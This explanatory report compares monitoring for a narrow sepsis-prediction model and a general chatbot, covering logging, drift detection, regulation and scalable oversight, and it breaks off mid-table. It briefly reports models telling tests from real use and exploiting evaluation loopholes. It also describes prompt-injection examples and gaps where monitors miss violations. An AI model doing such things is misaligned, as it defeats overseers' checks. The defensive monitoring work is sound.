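# Monitoring Narrow and General-Purpose AI Systems: Whether One Design Serves Both

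## Narrow and general-purpose systems, and the parts of a monitoring design

Monitoring an AI system means measuring what it does once people have started to use it. The software keeps records while it runs, and a person or another program checks them. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, describes this as collecting and analysing runtime data to determine whether a system continues to operate as expected. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards agency NIST, uses a looser definition that covers any measurement of a system in at least partial operation.

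A monitoring design specifies what the system should do, which events to record, what raises an alarm, who reviews the alarm and what happens next. Most established practice developed around models that make one kind of prediction, such as the chance that a borrower will default. Many organisations now also run language models that answer almost any request, and it isn't obvious that the older designs work for them. Naveed and colleagues warn against assuming that a design for one family of models will work unchanged for another.

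### Why testing before release is not enough

A developer tests a model on a sample of inputs and infers from the results how it will behave on all other inputs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives three conditions for that inference. The sample must be large enough to separate a real effect from noise, the test inputs must resemble the inputs that arrive in use, and a pass must reflect a lasting property of the model, not just an ability to pass that test.

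The developer of a narrow system can meet these conditions at release and stop meeting them later. For example, a hospital may change its laboratory supplier, or a software update may start filling in missing values with zeros, so the test result no longer reflects the data the system receives. Naveed and colleagues call the consequences silent failures, because the service stays up and returns well-formed answers while its predictions get worse.

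With a general-purpose system, problems begin earlier, with testing before release. If 1 in 10,000 conversations with a chatbot is harmful, a developer who tests 1,000 representative conversations has about a 90% chance of seeing no harm, and needs roughly 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Representative conversations are also hard to obtain before anyone has used the product. Passing a test may also be weak evidence of how the system will behave later. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

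Replaying old conversations helps somewhat. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method in which a developer takes the openings of past conversations, removes identifying details, has the new model write the next reply, and audits the replies. The developer can then estimate how often the model will misbehave and compare that estimate with what users later encounter. But the method requires records of earlier use, and the developer still has to monitor the model after release to check the estimate. The method works least well where the model uses tools, because a faithful replay may have to reconstruct outside conditions that have since changed, such as the contents of a mailbox.

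### From software operations to LLM observability

Software engineers tracked the response times, availability and failed requests of running services long before they monitored AI systems. By 2008, according to Rao and colleagues, the field was converging on DevOps, which combines software development with operations and automates quality checks. MLOps later extended this approach to machine learning. Its tools also compare current inputs with training data and track accuracy, because a model can make bad predictions even when its server is working properly.

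Vendors now offer "LLM observability" tools, sometimes under the names LLMOps and AgentOps, which store prompts, replies and intermediate steps so that an engineer can reconstruct what happened. Operators of language models also still need older measures, such as whether the server is up. Naveed and colleagues find that academic work concentrates on conventional prediction, while vendors and practitioners supply most of the material on generated text and agents.

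### Narrow systems, general-purpose systems and the cases in between

A narrow system, such as a spam filter, does one task with a fixed form of input and output. A general-purpose system takes open-ended requests across many tasks, including some its developer did not foresee. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act similarly defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The law firm Freshfields, summarising the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), notes that a model limited to transcribing speech falls outside the category even if it meets the guidelines' computing-power criterion.

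The difference between narrow and general-purpose systems matters for monitoring mainly because their outputs differ. A fraud score is a number, and the bank eventually learns whether there was fraud. A chatbot's reply has to be read by a person or another system, because two quite different replies may both be right and a fluent one may be wrong.

Many products fall between narrow and general-purpose systems because a company takes a general model and confines it to one task. How to monitor such a product depends heavily on how the company enforces that limit. Suppose a bank uses a language model to sort incoming email into five queues. If the surrounding software accepts only five possible labels, the bank can monitor the model much like any classifier, by counting the labels, comparing the counts with last month's, and checking each label against the queue where staff finally handled the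 email. If the bank instead puts the same model in a chat window with a written instruction to discuss only banking, customers can type anything, and the instruction makes stray answers less likely without ruling them out. The bank then has to monitor whether the model stays within its task, which is a general-purpose problem even though the product has a narrow purpose.

### Two invented systems and some basic terms

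Two invented systems make the comparison concrete. Neither stands for a real product, and the figures are there to keep the arithmetic easy.

The sepsis alert predicts which hospital patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It makes 2,000 predictions a day from 40 input fields, such as heart rate and laboratory results. Five percent of the predictions are wrong, and the hospital learns the outcomes within a week. The assistant is a general chatbot that handles 1,000,000 conversations a day. It uses tools in 5% of them, for instance to search the web or edit a file. One conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and there is no later outcome to identify which ones.

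Each system therefore produces 100 bad cases a day. A reviewer who reads 200 random cases a day will find about ten bad ones daily at the hospital, but only about one every fifty days among the assistant's conversations. The difference comes from the base rate, the share of cases that have the problem, which is 5% for the alert and 0.01% for the assistant.

A ground-truth label is an outcome that later shows whether an output was right. The sepsis alert has such labels, but Naveed and colleagues point out that corrective action can remove them. If a doctor treats a patient early because of an alert, the sepsis may never develop, and a correct alert then looks like a mistake.

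When labels are late or missing, engineers often compare current data with reference data, a sample from an earlier period, to look for drift, which is a change over time in the inputs, the outputs or the relation between inputs and correct answers. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), an earlier review, describes using changes in inputs and predictions as stand-ins for a fall in performance. These stand-ins are imperfect. The hospital's patients may get older with no loss of accuracy, or a new treatment may change what the same readings imply while the inputs look the same.

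A detector is any rule, statistic or model that turns recorded signals into an alarm. Its recall is the share of real problems it flags, its false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases it flags, and its precision is the share of flags that point to a real problem. If both systems use a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, the hospital's detector flags 90 wrong predictions and 19 sound ones, for a precision of 83%. The assistant's detector flags 90 harmful conversations and 9,999 harmless ones, for a precision below 1%, so its reviewers will spend nearly all their time on false alarms.

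### Three senses of scale

People who ask whether monitoring "scales" may mean scope, capability or volume. These can change separately, and they strain a monitor in different ways.

Scope is how many kinds of task the system handles. Suppose the assistant's users start to ask about medicine doses in Portuguese. Traffic and the model stay the same, but the operator has no rule about doses, no such conversations in the reference data, and perhaps no reviewer who reads Portuguese. A drift detector may well show that the topics have changed, but it can't show whether the answers are good.

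The more capable a model is, the harder its output can be to review. If an operator replaces a model that writes twenty-line scripts with one that writes two-thousand-line programs, a reviewer who could once spot an error in ten minutes may not find it in a day. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites work by Engels and colleagues on how the chance of successful oversight depends on the gap in capability between the overseer and the model. The sepsis alert mostly avoids this difficulty because, however sophisticated the model is, its predictions can be checked against whether the patient develops sepsis.

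Volume is how much traffic the system handles. Suppose 500 similar hospitals adopt the sepsis alert, so that it makes 1,000,000 predictions a day and gets 50,000 of them wrong. Nobody can investigate every error. At one hospital, chance alone moves the daily error rate by about one percentage point in either direction, so a rise from 5.0% to 5.1% can't be distinguished from chance. Across 500 hospitals, chance moves the rate by only about 0.04 points, so the same rise will be statistically significant whether or not two extra errors per hospital per day matter. Naveed and colleagues list this excessive sensitivity among the open problems. Higher volume also provides more labels, which make it easier to find a fault that affects only a small group of patients.

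Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of AI output will overwhelm human oversight long before the output exceeds what experts can understand. They find that leading open-source AI projects now produce more code with fewer human review comments per line. Comments per line are a rough measure of attention, and code review differs from reading customer conversations, so the finding doesn't show which problem will come first for a deployed assistant. But it does make it risky to plan only for output that experts can't understand.

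### The six stages of monitoring

Naveed and colleagues sort monitoring techniques by function into six stages. In the define stage, people choose the measures, reference data and thresholds. The observe stage collects telemetry (signals that the running system emits), logs (stored records of events) and traces (linked records of all the steps behind one request). In the detect stage, detectors turn this evidence into possible findings. The notify stage presents those findings to someone through an alert, a report or a dashboard. The analyse stage establishes whether a finding is real, how bad it is and what caused it. The respond stage changes the system's behaviour, so an alert that nobody acts on doesn't count as a response.

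At the hospital the stages follow one another at a comfortable pace.

- **Define:** the data team sets a weekly error limit of 7% and takes last year's patients as reference data.
- **Observe:** the software logs the 40 fields, each prediction and, within a week, each outcome.
- **Detect:** a nightly test compares every field with the reference data, and a weekly program computes the error rate.
- **Notify:** the team gets an email when either check fails.
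- **Analyse:** an analyst traces the errors to one ward, whose new machine reports blood lactate in different units.
- **Respond:** the team corrects the conversion and suspends predictions on that ward until it has checked the fix.

The assistant goes through the same stages with different contents.

- **Define:** the operator writes a policy in words, with rules such as "do not delete files without permission", because no single error rate captures what it wants.
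- **Observe:** the software logs the conversations and keeps traces for the 50,000 a day that involve tools.
- **Detect:** a small classifier screens everything, and an LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's output, reads whatever the classifier flags.
- **Notify:** the flags go into a queue with the most serious first, since an email for each would be useless.
- **Analyse:** reviewers read the trace to find out, say, whether the user asked for a deletion or a web page had planted the instruction.
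- **Respond:** the operator changes the model's instructions, restricts a tool or retrains the model.

Some responses have to happen before a person has analysed the problem. For example, if the assistant is about to delete a folder, an automatic guardrail has to block the action. The hospital can wait a week to measure its error rate, though it can't wait that long to treat a patient. In both cases, people still do much of the work. Naveed and colleagues find that detection and alerting are largely automated, while configuration and investigation depend heavily on human judgement.

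### The five layers that can fail

The stages describe the work of monitoring. Naveed and colleagues separately divide the system itself into five layers, and no source in their review monitors all five.

| Layer | What it contains | A fault in the sepsis alert | A fault in the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | Intake and preparation of data | Lactate arrives in the wrong units | An uploaded document loses its tables |
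| Inference | The path from prepared input to output, including the model | The model underrates risk in one age group | A fluent reply contains a false claim |
| Agentic | Planning, memory and use of tools | This layer is absent | The model emails a file to the wrong person |
| Serving infrastructure | Computers, networks and storage | An outage delays predictions | Replies slow down at busy hours |
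| Application and business | The setting in which people use the output | Nurses start to ignore the alerts | Users run generated code without testing it |

A fault can begin in one layer and show up in another. The lactate error starts in preprocessing, but the team first sees it as a rise in wrong predictions. The agentic layer exists only in systems built on generative models, and the final reply does not reliably show what happened in it. The reply may indicate that a task is finished even if the model looped through needless steps or reached the right result by an unsafe action.

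### Scalable oversight and everyday monitoring

Even with a complete set of logs, the assistant's operator still has to judge what is in them. Research on scalable oversight addresses this problem of supervising AI systems whose outputs are too many or too hard for people to check unaided. Published definitions differ in emphasis. Bodkin and colleagues trace the term to a 2016 paper by Amodei and others, who were concerned with making good use of limited human oversight during training. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, emphasize capability and want supervision that stays reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance.

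Bowman and colleagues tested a very simple version. They gave people hard multiple-choice questions and an unreliable chatbot to consult. Some questions came from specialist exams, and others concerned a story of about 5,000 words that participants had only five minutes to read. People with the chatbot scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. This is encouraging, but the results cover only four participants and 100 questions per task. The researchers could also tell when the method had worked because the questions had an answer key, which the assistant's operator does not have.

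More elaborate methods shift human effort to other tasks. In debate, AI systems argue for and against a claim, and a person judges the arguments instead of doing the underlying task. In recursive reward modelling, learned evaluators do part of the judging, and people supervise the evaluators. Process reward models grade each intermediate step of a task. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reports that results in mathematics favour step-by-step grading where each step has a checkable answer, but that open-ended agent work often lacks such answers. It also states that it is too early to rank the methods for agents in production.

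Everyday monitoring overlaps with this research mostly in the detect and analyse stages. Operators can chart response times without a theory of oversight, but they need one for an LLM judge, because it replaces a human reader and they need some reason to trust its verdicts. This matters more when the judge is weaker than the model it grades, a situation that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) places at the centre of scalable oversight. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case in which a frontier laboratory has used these protocols in production, so operators can't yet copy a proven approach from the leading developers.

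## What the system is held to by its specification and by law

Before an operator can detect a failure, someone has to decide what counts as one. For the sepsis alert, the hospital's data team needs a target variable (the thing the model predicts), a reference dataset and a limit on errors. The assistant's operator needs written documents: a behaviour specification that describes how the model should act, a usage policy that sets out what people may do with it, and severity levels that rank violations.

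### A standard made of numbers

The hospital's target variable, sepsis, is harder to define than it looks. It might mean a diagnosis that a doctor enters in the record, a billing code or a set of laboratory criteria, and these will give different results for some patients. The team also has to choose a time window, because a patient who falls ill long after a prediction probably shouldn't count as a missed case. Every later figure, including the 5% error rate, depends on these choices, and so does the comparison with last year's patients. If last winter was unusual, that comparison will make an ordinary winter look like drift.

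Setting the error limit also takes judgement. The alert makes 14,000 predictions a week, of which about 700 are wrong, and chance alone moves that number by about 26 in either direction. The team's limit of 7% corresponds to 980 errors, far more than chance would produce. The limit therefore reflects how much extra error the doctors will accept, not merely the point at which a real change can be told from noise. A rise from 5% to 6% would be real but still within the limit.

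A single limit can also be a poor standard. Suppose 60 of the 2,000 daily predictions concern patients who go on to develop sepsis. A model that never raises an alert would get only those 60 wrong, an error rate of 3%. It would pass the test more easily than the working model does, but it would be useless. The team therefore needs a separate limit on missed cases. Once the team has written that down, a program can apply the standard to every prediction as soon as the outcome is known, without anyone having to interpret it.

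### A standard made of sentences

The assistant's behaviour specification and its usage policy cover different failures. If a user asks for help stealing passwords and the assistant refuses, the user has broken the usage policy but the assistant has behaved well. If the assistant deletes a folder the user wanted to keep, it has broken its specification through no fault of the user. Reviewers use severity levels to decide what to read first. An operator might rank irreversible actions highest and rude replies lowest.

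Some developers publish their behaviour specifications. In OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, OpenAI's instructions take priority, followed by those of the developer who builds a product on the model, and then the user's. Text that the model finds in web pages, files or tool results has no authority by default. If a user asks for a summary of a web page that contains an instruction to email the user's contacts, the model should treat that instruction as information and not send any emails.

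A monitor can't check this rule as written, because "has no authority" doesn't appear in a log. The assistant's operator could turn it into a check in four steps.

1. Select the traces in which the assistant read outside text and then took an action that changed something, such as sending a message or deleting a file.
2. For each one, have an LLM judge decide whether the user or the developer asked for that action, or for a task that plainly required it.
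3. Allow the answers "yes", "no" and "can't tell", and make the judge identify the message that authorised the action.
4. Send every "no" and "can't tell" to a human reviewer, with the actions that are hardest to undo at the front of the queue.

If 2,000 of the 50,000 daily conversations with tools meet the first condition, the judge has a manageable number to read. Requests like "go through my inbox and deal with whatever needs doing" are harder to judge, because the Model Spec lets a user delegate authority and it is unclear how much this user has delegated. The user would probably want the assistant to send the budget file to a colleague who emails to ask for it, but probably not to a stranger. The operator may also require the assistant to ask before it sends a file to a new address. The judge then has to apply several rules instead of one, and OpenAI didn't write all of them.

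The operator can test whether the rule is clear enough by giving two reviewers the same 200 traces. If they disagree on 30, they agree only 85% of the time, and the operator will struggle to show that an LLM judge does much better. At that point, rewriting the rule makes more sense than tuning the judge.

The check can also miss violations because step one selects only actions. For example, a planted sentence might persuade the assistant to praise a product in its summary without using any tool, which would break the rule. The hospital's standard has gaps too, but the hospital compares each prediction with what happened to a patient, while the assistant's operator compares each action with someone's interpretation of the written rule.

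### What practitioners told NIST

People who monitor AI systems repeatedly raised this difficulty with standards when NIST asked about their work. Rao and colleagues drew on three workshops in April and May 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and on a review of 87 papers. One participant said that "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Others wanted to know how to set a performance baseline and how far a system could deviate from it before someone had to act.

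Two reviewers sorted the workshop comments into six categories, which were also used for excerpts from the papers. The categories work for both invented systems, as the examples in the last two columns show.

| Category | What people measure | A standard for the sepsis alert | A standard for the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | At most 7% of predictions are wrong in a week | Replies follow the behaviour specification |
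| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent | Predictions arrive within a minute of new readings | Replies start promptly at busy hours |
| Human factors | The quality and transparency of people's dealings with the system | Nurses can see which readings raised an alert | The assistant corrects users' mistakes even when they would prefer agreement |
| Security | Exposure to attacks and misuse | Only hospital software can submit readings | Planted instructions lead to no actions |
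| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and guidelines | The hospital keeps the records the law requires | The operator handles personal data lawfully |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects beyond single cases | Alerts don't pull staff away from other sick patients | Students who use it still learn to write |

The list of things to monitor therefore carries over quite well, but it is less clear whether the methods do. Rao and colleagues list as one barrier that monitoring is specific to each use case. One participant complained that metrics are calculated differently for different uses, which makes it hard to build a common monitoring platform. The developers of Clio, a tool that Anthropic uses to find patterns in conversations, warn that what they learn from one AI system may not hold for another with different capabilities and users.

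Workshops are a good way to find out what problems exist, since one engineer who has run into a problem is enough to put it on the list, but a poor way to find out how common or serious those problems are. For the two smaller workshops, the organisers invited people with insight into monitoring challenges, who may well have raised more difficulties than a random sample would have. The organisers took notes but made no recordings. Attendance is uncertain because the report gives a total of over 250, while its figures for the three workshops (33, 26 and 157) add up to 216. The literature review started with papers that NIST's own experts suggested, and it stopped at June 2025, so it leaves out more recent work on agents.

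Nobody at the workshops took a monitor from one system and ran it on another. "Use-case-specific" might mean that an operator has to build a new detector for every product, or only that the operator has to change the threshold on the same detector, which would take far less work. The study can't show which is right, and it lists how to carry validation from one setting to another as an open question.

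Participants also raised Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to lose its value once people make it a target. If managers judge the assistant's safety team by how few conversations it flags, the team can improve its score by making the detector less sensitive. A hospital team could also cheat by redefining sepsis, but that would be harder to hide because patients' records exist independently of the monitor.

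### Bank guidance before and after generative AI

Banks have had written expectations for model monitoring longer than most industries. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), numbered SR 26-2, replaced it in April 2026. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance isn't binding, and regulators won't criticize a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act if a bank manages its models so poorly that it engages in unsafe practices or breaks the law.

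The agencies describe ongoing monitoring as checking whether a model performs as expected when products, clients, data or markets change. How often a bank does this depends on the model and on how much the bank relies on it. The guidance also covers outcomes analysis, which compares the model's outputs with what later happened. Suppose a model predicts that 300 of 10,000 borrowers will default within a year, and 390 do. If borrowers default independently, chance would typically move the total by only about 17 either way, so either something is wrong with the model or the economy has changed. The bank might recalibrate the model, rebuild it, or apply an overlay, which is a manual adjustment to the model's output.

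The sepsis alert would fit this scheme almost unchanged, but a bank's customer-service chatbot would not. If the chatbot tells a customer that she can safely skip a payment, the bank has no predicted number to compare with an outcome.

But the agencies gave a different reason for leaving such systems out. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It offers no evidence that the methods fail on them, and it adds that a bank's existing risk management should guide its controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover. The OCC's accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), said that the regulators planned to ask the public for information about banks' use of these systems.

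US bank regulators increased their scrutiny of AI before they had the answers. In June 2026, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* cited unnamed sources who said the agencies were relying on existing frameworks for AI, including model risk management. By October, the regulators' questions had become more specific to agents. Sources in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) said regulators were asking what limits banks place on agents, how they monitor and approve the agents' actions, and how they would shut an agent down.

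In November, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a separate document on generative and agentic systems, announced a framework for bank examiners. Its title uses the federal government's new name for artificial intelligence. The OCC suggests controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, however simple or advanced the technology is. A basic rule-following agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

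The framework uses limits on what an agent may do in place of a predicted number. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that a bank may write down an agent's intended and excluded uses, the data and systems it can reach, the actions it can take, and when a person must review or suspend it. Much of this is easier to check than a broad rule of conduct. If an agent may issue refunds of up to $100, a program can find every larger refund without using a language model to judge them. An $80 refund to the wrong customer would still pass that check, so the bank needs more than a list of permissions. Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) notes that a bank may need both the agent's statement of purpose and its activity records to assess whether it stayed within its authority.

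The OCC also wants examiners to consider rare events. According to Morrison Foerster, monitoring may cover both average performance and infrequent failures that could cause serious harm. An average alone is not enough for the assistant, because if its harmful conversations doubled from 100 to 200 a day, the share of sound conversations would fall only from 99.99% to 99.98%.

Validation before launch also loses some of its value for language models. A bank's loan-default model can stay the same after testing, but a vendor may change a language model that the bank rents. Even an unchanged language model may answer the same question differently on two occasions. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC recognises that validation at a single point in time may be insufficient for such systems.

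According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the OCC treats some principles of model risk management as instructive for generative and agentic systems, with changes to how often banks do the work, how much it covers and how independent the reviewers are. This is more useful than the April exclusion for judging whether the older methods transfer, because it identifies what might have to change. It is still a supervisor's judgement, without a published test to support it. The framework also creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it.

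### Two sets of duties in the EU

The EU AI Act creates binding monitoring duties, and the strictest depend on what people use a system for. Hiring and credit scoring, for example, count as high-risk uses whether the software is a simple statistical model or a chatbot.

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and follow how it operates. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 places similar record-keeping duties on the deployer, such as a hospital that uses a sepsis alert. The deployer must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Under Article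 72, the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law of 2026, postponed the duties to December 2, 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their field of use, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. The sepsis alert could belong to the second group if it qualifies as medical-device software.

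The duties for general-purpose models began earlier, in August 2025, and concern the model more than any particular use. Article 53 requires the provider to document how it trained and tested the model, and to give information to companies that build on it. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Providers of these models must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and attack, and track and report serious incidents. Neither article requires an event log of each use or sets a period for keeping one.

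The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to show compliance, fills part of this gap. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the models with systemic risk. Companies that sign it commit to gathering information about a model after release and to reporting serious incidents by fixed deadlines. The shortest deadline is two days, for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

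The two sets of duties can apply to the same model. Suppose a recruitment agency sets up the assistant to rank job applicants. Under Article 25, the agency can become the provider of a high-risk system, and it must then arrange the logging and the monitoring plan. A student who asks the same model to improve an essay creates none of these duties. An operator who doesn't know about the recruitment agency may not realise that the stricter duties apply, so discovering unforeseen uses matters partly for legal reasons.

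EU legislators assigned duties by use and by a company's place in the supply chain, so this division isn't a finding about monitoring methods. They evidently thought that a chatbot used for hiring could keep logs and follow a monitoring plan just as a narrow hiring model can, but they didn't test whether the same detectors would find the errors in both.

### Medical devices and the limits of the legal evidence

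The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has so far made less of a distinction between narrow and general-purpose AI. On September 30, 2025, it asked the public how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in actual use (Covington, *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) covers generative AI along with other kinds, with the same questions for all of them. The agency asked which metrics people use, where their data come from, what prompts a closer evaluation, and how they balance expert review against automated checks. It was particularly interested in methods already in use at scale with patients or health workers.

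The FDA made its request because tests on past data or fixed benchmarks aren't designed to predict behaviour in changing clinical conditions. That reason applies to the sepsis alert as much as to a chatbot that answers patients' questions. The request closed on December 1, 2025. It proposed no rule, and the FDA described it as neither draft nor final guidance, so the shared list of questions doesn't mean that the agency expects the same answers for both kinds of system.

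The bank agencies separated systems by technology, the EU did so mostly by use, and the FDA asked about everything together. These approaches differ too much for any of them to settle how well monitoring methods transfer. The bank that uses a language model to sort email into five queues can monitor it by outcomes analysis, much as SR 26-2 describes, but the model is generative, so on a plain reading the guidance doesn't cover it. The guidance also excludes the same model in an open chat window, so it treats the two products alike even though outcomes analysis suits only the email sorter. The exclusion probably reflects the regulators' caution about a fast-changing technology, and it is weak evidence about whether a particular monitoring method would work on it.

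## What to record in telemetry and logs

A bank can check that its agent never refunds more than $100 only if its software records the amount of every refund. An operator usually can't recover a detail that nobody saved, so engineers must decide what to keep before they know what they will investigate. For the sepsis alert, they can save nearly everything, because each prediction has the same 40 inputs and one output. The assistant's conversations have no fixed form, take up far more space, and often contain things users would not want a stranger to read.

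### What each signal can show

| Signal | Sepsis alert | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Latency and errors | Yes | Yes |
| Input fields | Yes, 40 per prediction | Only a few, such as language and type of account |
| Scores | Yes, the predicted risk | Only from detectors that grade the conversation |
| Prompts and responses | No | Yes |
| Retrieved documents | No | In some conversations |
| Tool calls | No | In 5% of conversations |
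| User feedback | Yes, how nurses respond to alerts | Yes, ratings and complaints from a few users |
| Model version | Yes | Yes |
| Prompt version | No | Yes |
| Outcome labels | Yes, within a week | No |

Latency (the time a system takes to respond) and error counts reveal outages, overloaded servers and broken connections, but not silent failures such as lactate values in the wrong units. A slowdown in the assistant is ambiguous, because users may have asked for longer documents that week. Engineers can check whether this is the cause by timing the first words separately from the full reply.

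Input fields let the hospital find missing values, impossible readings and old measurements. To detect training-serving skew, where the software prepares data differently in use than in training, the hospital has to log each value both as it arrived and after preparation. The assistant's few fields are useful mainly for sorting requests into groups. An operator can see, for example, that complaints come mostly from Portuguese speakers, but not what those users asked.

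If the hospital logs the alert's score, such as a 0.41 risk of sepsis, it can later work out how many alerts a different threshold would have produced. It can also check whether about 40% of the patients who score near 0.4 develop sepsis. Neither is possible if the log contains only "alert" or "no alert". The assistant has no equivalent score. A language model assigns probabilities to words, but a likely sentence can still be false. A detector can score the assistant's output, but the detector is also a model and may be wrong in the same way every time.

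Prompts and responses are the most informative data to log for an assistant. A reviewer who reads them can spot an insult, a needless refusal or dangerous advice. But the text doesn't prove that a factual claim is true, and it may not show why the user asked. Rao and colleagues note that even the developers of Clio couldn't definitively determine users' intentions from their requests.

Some replies also depend on retrieved documents, which the software finds and adds to the prompt. Naveed and colleagues recommend evaluating the search and the written reply separately. Suppose the assistant tells a customer that she has 14 days to return a coat, when the shop allows 30. If the retrieved page listed 14 days, the page was out of date. If it listed 30, the model introduced the error, and if the search found nothing, the model probably generated the number without a source. The log has to keep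 the retrieved text so that reviewers can tell these cases apart, because someone may correct the page the next day.

A record of a tool call contains the tool's name, the arguments (the details the model passed to it) and the result. The record shows what the assistant tried to do and what the tool reported back, which may differ from what happened. For example, a mail tool can report success before the message bounces. Judging whether a whole series of calls made sense is harder and needs separate methods.

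User feedback is easy to collect but biased. One participant in the NIST workshops warned that people ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Suppose 5% of the assistant's conversations leave the user dissatisfied, and 10% of those users leave a rating, compared with 1% of satisfied users. The operator would receive 5,000 bad ratings and 9,500 good ones a day, so 34% of the ratings would be bad. A sudden rise in that share would still deserve attention. But users can't report mistakes they haven't noticed, and a confident false answer may well get a good rating.

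Version numbers make other signals much more useful because an analyst can compare results before and after a change, though they don't measure quality on their own. The hospital needs to record the versions of its model, data preparation and alert rule. The assistant's operator needs to record the versions of the model, written instructions, tool list and detectors, since its staff may change any of these without changing the others.

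There is little evidence about which signals help most. Of the 78 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 contain no formal evaluation and only nine describe a test in live production. Engineers therefore choose signals mainly from experience.

### One log record for each system

The following invented record covers a single sepsis prediction.

| Field | Example | Use |
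|---|---|---|
| Record ID | 0072-8f31 | Lets staff find this prediction again |
| Time | October 5, 2026, 14:20:07 | Places it before or after a change |
| Record format | Version 3 | Identifies the meaning of the other fields |
| Patient code | P-55120 | Links the prediction to a later diagnosis without using a name |
| Ward | 4B | Helps to find a fault in one place |
| Versions | Model 2.4.1, data preparation 1.9, alert rule 6 | Separates the effects of different changes |
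| Inputs as received | Lactate 28 mg/dL and 39 others, with measurement times | Reveals missing or old readings |
| Inputs after preparation | Lactate 3.1 mmol/L and 39 others | Reveals a faulty conversion |
| Score | 0.41 | Allows the team to test other thresholds |
| Decision | Alert, because the score exceeded 0.30 | Shows what the nurses saw |
| Latency and errors | 180 milliseconds, no error | Reveals technical faults |
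| Staff response | Nurse opened the alert at 14:26, antibiotics at 15:05 | Helps to explain why sepsis may not follow |
| Outcome | Blank until October 12, then "sepsis" | Shows whether the prediction was right |

Suppose a user asks the assistant to find September's invoice and email it to her accountant. The assistant sends it to the accountant she used two years ago.

| Field | Example | Use |
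|---|---|---|
| Conversation and trace IDs | C-9140, T-77d2 | Link the conversation to every step behind the reply |
| Time | October 5, 2026, 09:12:30 to 09:12:38 | Places it before or after a change |
| Record format | Version 12 | Identifies the meaning of the other fields |
| User code and data terms | U-3308, delete content after 30 days | Protects the user's name and sets a deletion date |
| Model | Operator requested "large", "large-0918" replied | Reveals a substitution by the supplier |
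| Other versions | Instructions 57, tool list 14, harm detector 8 | Separates the effects of different changes |
| Full model input | Link to the instructions, earlier messages and request | Shows what the model had to work with |
| Retrieved documents | Copies of the invoice and of a contact note from 2024 | Shows where the model's facts came from |
| Tool call | Send email to the address in the 2024 note, invoice attached, result "accepted" | Shows what the assistant did |
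| Approval | Assistant did not ask for any | Shows whether the user could have stopped it |
| Reply | "I've sent the invoice to your accountant." | Shows what the user saw |
| Length | 6,200 tokens in, 310 out, normal finish | Helps to check costs and find cut-off text |
| Latency and errors | 8.2 seconds, no error | Reveals technical faults |
| Detector score | 0.02 for harm | Allows the operator to test other thresholds |
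| User feedback | Complaint on October 9 | Prompts an investigation |

Tokens are the pieces of words that language models process. The assistant's record has no outcome field because no outcome will be reported. Its error count, detector score and reply all look fine, and the mistake is visible only in the address and the contact note.

Records from narrow and general-purpose systems have much the same fields for identifiers, times, versions, latency and errors, so an engineer could use the same design and software for those fields. The content needs different handling, because a program can average a thousand lactate readings and compare them with last month's, but it can't average a thousand requests about invoices.

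### Traces and spans

A trace consists of spans, one for each model call, search or tool call made to handle a request. Each span has a start time, an end time, the trace's ID and usually the ID of its parent, the span that started it. The trace for the invoice has six spans.

| Span | Parent | Duration | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 8.2 s | The whole request |
| 2 | 1 | 2.1 s | The model asks for a search |
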